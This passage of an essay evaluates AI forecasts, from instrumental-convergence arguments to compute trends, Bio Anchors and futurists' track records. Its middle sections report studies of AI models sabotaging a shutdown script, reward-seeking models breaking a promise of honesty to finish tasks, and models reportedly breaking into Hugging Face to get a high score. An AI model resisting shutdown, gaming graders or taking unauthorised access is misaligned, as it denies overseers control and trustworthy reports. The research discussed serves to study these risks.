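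The comparison with ice makes the forecast look more secure than it is. Physicists know that the ice has melted in almost all possible arrangements of its molecules. Nobody has a comparable count of possible goals, weighted by how likely training is to produce each one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, points out that a similar count would predict that neural networks cannot learn. Far more networks fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet training usually finds one that succeeds on both. The history of human taste is better evidence, because it concerns a real process that produced goals, but it is only one case.

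The forecast also requires the machine to pursue its goals over the long term, people to fail to correct those goals, and the machine to be able to overpower everyone. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one machine could get that far ahead. If strange goals and these three conditions each had an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Yudkowsky objects to such calculations because they tend to leave out other routes to the same outcome. His objection is fair, but someone who calls the outcome easy to predict still has to show that those routes exist or that each condition is nearly certain.

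### Whether machines will pursue goals coherently

Instrumental convergence assumes that a machine's actions serve the same aims from one occasion to the next. Omohundro argued that machines would become coherent in this way because incoherence is wasteful. Suppose a machine prefers site A to site B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to move to a site it prefers. Starting at A, it pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A, spending £3 to end up where it started. It will then do the same again. If it can redesign itself, it has a reason to remove the cycle from its preferences.

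But a machine can avoid such losses without having any ambitions. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that only twitches. Its behaviour is coherent if its utility function gives the highest score to twitching at every moment. To predict that a machine will seek resources, a forecaster has to assume that the machine's goals concern what happens in the world, and preferably what happens some time ahead.

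Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered four possible problems for the theory. One was that people, the most intelligent agents we know, often want conflicting things, change their minds and cannot say what their final goals are. Another was self-reference, since a machine whose goal was to acquire a different goal would have no reason to protect the one it had. Häggström thought the criticisms called for caution but were far from conclusive.

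*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) observes that Bostrom's replies to critics of orthogonality rely on the possibility of machines whose final goals are stable and overwhelming. Showing that someone could build such a machine is much easier than showing that the usual methods will produce one.

People with very different and inconsistent aims still try to stay alive and earn money, so human inconsistency doesn't refute the theory. Instrumental convergence may need only moderate coherence, although the less coherent a machine is, the less confidently anyone can apply the theory to it.

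### A tendency and its strength

Even a perfectly coherent machine might have only a slight reason to seek power. Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of booking a flight. Taking over a second computer would raise this to 99.5 per cent if nobody noticed, but there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody would notice and stop the machine. The takeover would reduce its chance of success to 0.98 × 0.995, or about 97.5 per cent, so it should leave the second computer alone.

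Whether a machine gains by seeking power depends on the size of the task, the value of the extra resources and the chance of getting caught. Turner's theorem gives the proportion of goals that favour an option, but not how much they favour it. Omohundro's argument also gives the direction of the tendency but not its strength. This makes the theory hard to test on today's machines, because a machine that doesn't seek power may lack the tendency or may have too little to gain. A more capable machine with the same goal might have a much better chance of success.

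### Tests of consistent preferences and errors

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They took 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, reversing the order to check for a bias towards the first answer. They then fitted utility scores to each model's choices, and the fit was better for more capable models. They also looked for cycles like the one between the three sites. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

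Omohundro had predicted that advanced systems would come to have utility functions, but he expected them to do so by improving themselves, which these models had not done. Imitation of human writing could explain the trend at least as well as his theory. People who write about money, health and death mostly rank them in consistent ways, and a better model of human text should reproduce those rankings more accurately.

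The test's design also matters, because a model that has to choose between two answers cannot express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that much of this pattern disappeared when they allowed a neutral answer. Even consistent answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence that a model will act on them.

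Alexander Hägele, Aryo Pradipta Gema, Henry Sleight and colleagues looked for coherence in models' mistakes in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. One that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

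They tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on science questions, programming and safety questionnaires. In every case, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its failures were. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had already predicted in 2023 that more intelligent systems would behave less coherently, which contradicts Omohundro's forecast. Imitation probably doesn't explain the effect of length, but the definition of incoherence could explain part of it. A beginner at chess blunders differently each game while consistently trying to win, so variance in the models' answers may come from a lack of skill rather than a lack of stable aims. The results are good evidence that models' mistakes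 on long tasks are often unsystematic, but much weaker evidence about whether their goals are.

### A test of staying switched on

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tested one of Omohundro's drives more directly in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Its researchers gave models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut down their computer. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

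Theory had predicted this behaviour almost exactly, since a machine that is switched off cannot finish its problems. But the test gave the models two conflicting tasks without making clear which took priority. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reworded the instructions to state that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared (*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, 2025). Imitation is another possible cause, because models are trained on many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off.

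Omohundro could accept both results, because he claimed only that the drives would appear unless somebody counteracted them, and a clear instruction may be enough to do that. This makes his forecast hard to refute. To make it possible to grade, he would have had to say how much counteracting a machine of a given ability would need.

### Reward-seeking

The clearest evidence of a predicted trait comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that, instead of learning to do what its designers intended. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

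Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that got high rewards in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles. It hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. By contrast, a model that decides not to cheat because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well.

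In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to distinguish models that behave the same way for different reasons by changing what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of each model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If both copies write code the way they believe the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

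The researchers first trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

They then applied it to copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the odds of breaking the promise were when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing.

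| Copy of o3 | Broke promise, believing grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing grader rewards honesty | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2 times |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 68 times |

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

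Well before these tests, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, predicted reward-seeking by reasoning about how models are trained. She argued in 2022 that models trained on human ratings would learn to do whatever earned high ratings, even when this was not what people wanted. Omohundro's theory of rational agents had suggested instead that a chess machine would guard against counterfeit wins, because its goal was to win real games. The two predictions are compatible if training makes a high score the machine's real goal.

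Imitation cannot easily explain the increase during training. The earlier and later copies of o3 had learned from the same human text, and differed in that the later ones had undergone more reinforcement learning. The fake documents also described only what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to copy. The later copies had not just become more responsive to documents in general, either. When the researchers tested conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, the coding results changed little over the training run.

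The test's design could still have affected the size of the result. Documents about promises made honesty more prominent, and the earlier copy broke its promise much less often after reading either set than before. A commenter on LessWrong's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objected that safety training would probably have strengthened the leadership's side, and that it was odd for company executives to have a strict policy on quotation marks. Both objections are reasonable, but they limit the study's evidence about finished products more than its evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

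The result may also not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no effect in a small version of the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Meinke, who worked on the original study, still thinks that models now become reward-seeking fairly generally. He cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score. If he is right about the cause, access to other people's computers was a means to an end, much as Omohundro expected. But a controlled experiment can distinguish that explanation from others better than a single incident can.

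Reward-seeking is also much more modest than the traits Yudkowsky and Soares fear. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so many copies of one would generally not share a goal. People could satisfy many such machines with few resources. Redwood Research still expects wildly superhuman reward-seekers to pose an enormous risk of escaping human control, and concludes that developers will eventually have to learn how to avoid making them.

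### Why traits spread during training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood proposed a way to study how to predict which traits training will produce. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it against several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work on many kinds of task.

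Variety might matter because it gives a model less practice at tricks for particular tasks than at habits that apply to all of them. Suppose there is enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all at one task, a model can practice a trick that works only on that task 10,000 times. If they are divided evenly among 1,000 tasks, it can practice each such trick only ten times. But on every attempt, it can still practice working out what the grader will check.

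An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached the same prediction with a simple mathematical model in which ways of thinking that lead to higher rewards become more common, and practice on one task partly carries over to similar ones. Reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, provided that it helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied tasks it needs, with each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplying the required number by roughly the same factor. The post warned that some of its assumptions were unrealistic. One reader noted that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, so being widely useful is not unique to reward-seeking.

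The prediction about variety came before van der Weij and colleagues' paper, but after researchers had seen models reason about their graders. It therefore counts as a forecast of when reward-seeking will grow, but not of whether it exists. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew over a training run, but they did not vary the mix of tasks, so their results leave the forecast largely untested.

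In this theory, training selects among traits, many of which the model first learns by imitating human text. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which traits that are already common before reinforcement learning get more practice and so spread further. Test results also depend on which traits researchers choose to count and how they recognise them. If researchers group several motives together as reward-seeking, they may correctly predict that reward-seeking will become more common without knowing which of those motives a model has.

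A model might seek high scores because it cares about the score itself, or because it wants to avoid being retrained in a way that changes some other goal. The second motive would be a case of the goal-guarding that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that would do equally well in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

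Experiments on small agents also suggest how much a forecaster would need to know. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Which goals the agents pursued there depended on which features had been most salient. A forecaster could not have predicted these goals just from knowing that the agents were good at their tasks, but would have had a reasonable chance after learning their training history.

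## How well projections of computing power have held up

The dates that Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge gave all depended on computing getting steadily cheaper. Enough time has passed to compare their projections with actual machines. Researchers have also measured how reliable such trends are across many technologies, which gives a standard for judging the projections.

### How reliable technology trends are

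Forecasters mostly use two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane production, holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, including computer memory, solar panels, chemicals and beer. The researchers applied each rule to data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what followed, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies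 as between rules.

Moore's and Wright's laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows by a steady percentage. If a product's cumulative production doubles every two years and its cost halves every two years, then its cost also halves with each doubling of production, and both laws fit perfectly. Their forecasts differ only when that growth speeds up or slows down. If factories stopped making the product, Moore's law would still imply falling costs, while Wright's law would imply that costs stay the same.

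Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that Wright's law clearly outperforms Moore's law only when growth in production has fluctuated a great deal, which it rarely has. Moore's law is about as good for predicting the price of computing in a given year, and it doesn't require a forecast of how many chips people will buy.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is the previous year's, plus a constant average change and a random shock:

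y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift and n is the shock. Shocks accumulate, because an unusually bad year raises the starting point for every year after it. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a shock (its standard deviation), then:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

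The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second, τ²/m, comes from an error in the estimated drift, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. With few past data, the second term soon becomes the larger one. In a forecast 20 years ahead based on five yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each fitted to only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The researchers added a correction for this and chose its size to match the errors, which makes the match less impressive, though a single number worked for almost all the horizons. Forecasts improved when they used more past years. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly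 slower than forecast.

The researchers started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. The test therefore shows how well existing improvement trends continue, but it doesn't help predict which technologies will have such a trend. This is a small problem for computing, which had been getting cheaper for decades before anyone made these forecasts.

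Transistors are the best example for computing. Over 38 years of data, K was 0.24 and the drift was −0.50, which means the cost halved about every 17 months. The table shows what the corrected formula gives for a forecast based on all 38 years.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 per cent range | Equivalent error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times cheaper | 1.0 to 2.7 times | 1 year |
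| 10 | 150 times cheaper | 15 to 1,500 times | 5 years |
| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | 590 to 820,000 times | 7 years |

These ranges look enormous, but as with Moravec's estimate of the brain, even a large error changes the date only modestly.

Other tests give similar results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes one in which researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range, though four years is a short horizon. The review also describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which every method, including asking experts, underestimated how fast costs would fall. Trend forecasts are therefore not always too optimistic.

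### Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves

Moravec expected about $1,000 to buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 graphics card for $1,599. It does about 83 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and about 165 trillion on the 16-bit numbers often used for neural networks. That is about 5 × 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second per $1,000. Moravec's projection, made 24 years earlier, was right to within a factor of two, much closer than Farmer and Lafond's formula would suggest.

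Kurzweil's 2001 formula overestimated the growth of computing power. It implied that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. His 2024 graph shows a price of eight dollars per trillion calculations per second, at which $1,000 bought about 1.25 × 10^14, an eightieth of his forecast. The table compares his formula with two simpler rules that start from the same point, his figure of 10^9.4 for 2000.

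| Method | Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1 × 10^16 |
| One doubling every year | 2 × 10^16 |
| One doubling every 17 months | 2 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil's later graph | 1.25 × 10^14 |

Computing power was doubling about every year when Kurzweil wrote, but that pace was unusually fast and did not last. The transistor's long-run rate of improvement would have given a much better forecast, which agrees with Farmer and Lafond's finding that forecasts are better when they use more years of past data. Kurzweil also assumed that engineers would learn to do brain-like calculations at a hundredth of the usual cost, and that hundredfold saving is about as large as his error.

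Neither man's curve shows how much the hardware changed. Intel's first Pentium processor ran at 60 million cycles per second in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004. Another twenty years at that rate would have made processors over a thousand times faster. Instead, the fastest desktop processors of 2024 ran at about 6 billion cycles per second.

The cause was heat. For decades, whenever engineers shrank a transistor they could also lower its voltage, so a chip could have more and faster transistors without getting hotter. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Some engineers saw the problem coming. In 2001, the year of Kurzweil's essay, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that if trends continued, processors would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor.

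Engineers responded by putting many processors on each chip and running them in parallel. Kurzweil had correctly predicted that some new approach would continue the trend, although he expected it to be three-dimensional circuits. But parallel hardware helps only programs that people can divide up. If a tenth of a program's work must happen in sequence, even a thousand processors make it less than ten times faster. On such a program, a $1,000 computer of the 2020s fell far short of Moravec's figure.

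The work of a neural network is easy to divide among many processors because it consists mostly of multiplications that do not depend on each other. The computing capacity available to neural networks therefore continued to grow at its earlier rate. A forecaster in 1998 could not have known this without knowing what kind of program would succeed, so even this forecast of capacity depended partly on the nature of the machines.

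To predict training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, a forecaster has to predict budgets as well as the price of computing. GPT-3's training, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have taken one of Moravec's $1,000 computers 95 years, so OpenAI had to pay for thousands of processors. Moravec had ruled out spending on that scale to imitate one human, but a trained model can serve millions of people at once.

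### The Biological Anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report tried to estimate when companies would be able to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) calls it the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and compares its assumptions with later events.

Cotra's calculation had four inputs:

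- how much training compute transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020
- how quickly better methods would reduce that amount
- how quickly computing would get cheaper
- how much companies would spend on a single training run

The forecast date is when the amount companies can afford overtakes the amount they need.

Cotra based the first input on several comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the title. One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, thirty years of life come to about 10^24 FLOP. A far larger one was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution, most of them in nematode worms. Between these were estimates for training a network roughly as powerful as a brain, which depended on whether the network had to learn tasks that take seconds or plans whose results take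 years to appear. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability for each year, with a median in the early 2050s.

Nobody can score Cotra's median forecast yet, because a forecast of even odds by 2053 can look unlikely long before it can be shown wrong. But people can score its inputs. Alexander uses a 2025 review by John Crox, based on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Cotra came quite close on spending and the price of computing, which is impressive because it amounts to predicting the boom in data centres before it happened. She did not account for companies also running their training for longer.

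Her largest error was about algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that achieves the same performance with less computation. She expected it to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Epoch AI put the figure at 200 per cent, tripling efficiency each year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a company uses ten times as much computation as before and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

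Alexander describes the gap in computing power between GPT-3 and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. The number of years needed to close it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs, according to Alexander | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
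| The same, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's measurements | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting a single input removes most of the error. By comparison, if the estimate of the computation needed were ten times too low, the date would move by less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate.

The first row's date of 2042, however, is about a decade earlier than Cotra's median. Reaching 10^12 in 2053 would take average growth of only about 2.3-fold a year. The dates differ partly because Cotra expected growth to slow once spending on training had become a noticeable share of the economy. Alexander may also have made a mistake, since he also gives 3.6-fold as Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical computing. If Cotra's figure was lower, she underestimated the growth of effective compute by even more than he thinks.

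Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the amount required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet improve its efficiency directly, as they can on a narrow benchmark.

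Cotra's reduction caused about three tenths of the error, and the study's figure caused the rest. Alexander thinks the study's figure was wrong because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with few large improvements left to find. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra did not have this research, and she acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

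Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests how uncertain Cotra should have been. With seven years of data and a 30-year horizon, τ is 30 and τ²/m is about 129. If algorithmic progress behaves like the technologies they studied, about four fifths of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the rate. But Cotra's model used a single fixed rate for algorithmic progress in each scenario. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led Apollo Research, argued that her report was overconfident because it treated such rates as known constants. Alexander notes that the report gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now think most likely.

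Cotra and others revised the forecast as new data came in. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's date from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's newer measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030. These dates are more informed than the original, but they come from the same kind of calculation, and a future change in the rates could make them later by just as much.

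### The dispute over the method

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine will need, because engineers will not build the machine the way evolution built the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted that thinking machines would arrive once computers could be supplied with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find a new kind of method before the 2050s, which would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant.

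Alexander agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but disagrees with his reason. He argues that by 2026 no new method had overturned the old trends, and that progress had come mostly from larger data centres and steady improvements in efficiency. The most important change came around 2024, when companies began having models do much more computation while answering a question. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain Cotra's error.

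Someone replied to Alexander in 2026 that this was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's models had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet it was much more capable. Someone else replied that extra computation when a model answers soon becomes expensive, so it gives a one-time gain without changing the long-run trend.

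This disagreement is hard to settle because the idea of effective compute is flexible. If a new method improves results as much as ten times more computation would, a forecaster can count it as a tenfold gain in efficiency, whether it is a minor adjustment or an entirely new way of training. Progress measured this way will often look smooth. Yudkowsky's prediction is also hard to grade, because he did not say how large a change would count and gave no date to compare with Cotra's.

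The rejoinder also criticised the way Cotra combined the anchors. Averaging several estimates reduces error if each is a reasonable attempt to measure the same thing, but it cannot make an irrelevant estimate informative. Alexander admits that some of the anchors were strange, but notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The middle estimates alone give almost the same date. The strange anchors therefore had little effect on the result, but the middle estimates could still be wrong.

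Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, renewed his criticism and complained that the 30-year median had influenced which research received funding. A researcher funded by Open Philanthropy replied that its staff had acted on the possibility that advanced AI would arrive much earlier. He considered the report's approach a bad way to predict when advanced AI would arrive, but better than any alternative. He said that people had compared natural and artificial devices in a few other fields and found fairly similar gaps in efficiency, though he admitted that this evidence was limited and fragile.

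He also blamed the late date mainly on the report's failure to include AI speeding up its own development. Alexander thinks this effect had barely begun. His explanation fits the measured rates better, at least for the period they cover.

Errors in a rough estimate can partly cancel. If a calculation multiplies five numbers, and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Cotra's errors did not cancel, because she underestimated almost every source of growth. But she stated her assumptions separately, so others could find the one that mattered most and replace it, which they could not have done with a bare statement that AI would arrive in 30 years. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed the weakness of her estimate of algorithmic progress early on, though as a side point in an argument about Moore's law.

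### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress caused most of the error, so the forecast can improve only if people can measure that progress well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers usually define it. They plot performance against training compute for an old method and a new one. If the new method reaches a given performance with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. Epoch AI's usual estimate, repeated in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, is that the compute needed to develop a model with a given performance falls by two-thirds each year.

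Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks to place models on a common scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If physical computing grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows nearly 22-fold, and twelve orders of magnitude take nine years. Doubling the estimate of algorithmic progress therefore brings the date forward by less than three years, much less than the effect of correcting Cotra's original figure.

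It is not always clear what counts as a better algorithm. When a company trains on more chips, its engineers have to find new ways to keep them all busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that an outsider who sees the chips still running at the same fraction of their maximum speed will credit the whole gain to computing power, although the gain also took a lot of ingenuity.

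Many methods also work better at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Someone who tested it only on small models would call it a minor improvement. This dependence on scale also means that growth in computing and algorithmic progress are not independent, although multiplying them assumes they are. If companies stopped building larger data centres, the measured rate of algorithmic progress might fall too.

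The companies have better data than outsiders, and in December 2026 Anthropic released some of its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities (Kaplan, 2026). He said Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available, with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

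Commenters on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the limit includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. One thought that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded the limit, since the statement covers only most of the year's releases.

If outsiders overestimate how fast training compute grows, they also underestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose they believe that a company's training compute grew 16-fold in two years, and they correctly infer from its models' performance that effective compute grew 144-fold. They will conclude that algorithms became nine times as efficient, a threefold gain each year. If training compute really grew only fourfold, algorithms became 36 times as efficient, a sixfold gain each year. A forecaster who therefore thinks progress depends mainly on data centres will expect a shortage of chips to slow it much more than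 it would.

Kaplan's account also fits some outside estimates better than others. Epoch AI's figures are a threefold gain in efficiency and a 3.6-fold gain in computing, which means that algorithms contribute about 46 per cent of the growth in effective compute. With the sixfold estimate for efficiency, they contribute 58 per cent. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of overall AI progress. Even so, Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

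### Whether capacity is the easy part

The price of computing has been fairly easy to forecast for those who picked the right measure. Moravec's projection was still accurate 25 years later, and a forecaster who trusted the long-run trend would have been off by only a year or so for 2023. A projection of processor speed would have failed completely, but projecting computing power per dollar worked because engineers changed how the machines worked.

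Training compute is harder to project because it depends on what a few companies decide to spend. Cotra predicted the trend well for about five years, which is encouraging, but her forecast covered 30 years. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders may not know how much computation companies are using even now, so their projections may start from the wrong figure.

Effective compute is even harder to project, and it only partly measures capacity because it includes the value of new ideas, which Popper said nobody could predict. Forecasters have done better than he suggested, since these ideas have arrived in large enough numbers that people can at least estimate a rate of improvement, as they once did for chess programs. But estimates of the yearly gain still differ by a factor of two, and none of them describes the ideas. A forecaster in 2020 who had put a threefold yearly gain into Cotra's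 model would have got a much earlier date, but would have known no more about what companies would train their models to do.

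## How accurate futurists' long-range forecasts have been

Futurists mostly forecast in words, so someone has to judge whether each forecast came true, whereas anyone can check a forecast of the price of computing by looking up a number. That judgment can affect a futurist's success rate more than the forecasts themselves do. Graders have put Kurzweil's rate as low as 7 per cent and as high as 94.

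### Technology forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 the American military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. They listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (absurd). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of the forecasts met that standard.

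The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. They gave their worst ratings to two forecasts of human hibernation, to the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and to cheap ground-based missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims on the list. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list more than 83 per cent likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. His arithmetic is convincing, but Kahn and Wiener also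 wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so it is hard to know how seriously they meant the figure.

A stricter test in 2013 gave worse results. Fye and colleagues graded forecasts that each named a year for some technical event. They allowed an error, early or late, of up to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, something forecast in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. The researchers removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their result is a poor guide to horizons as long as Kahn and Wiener's.

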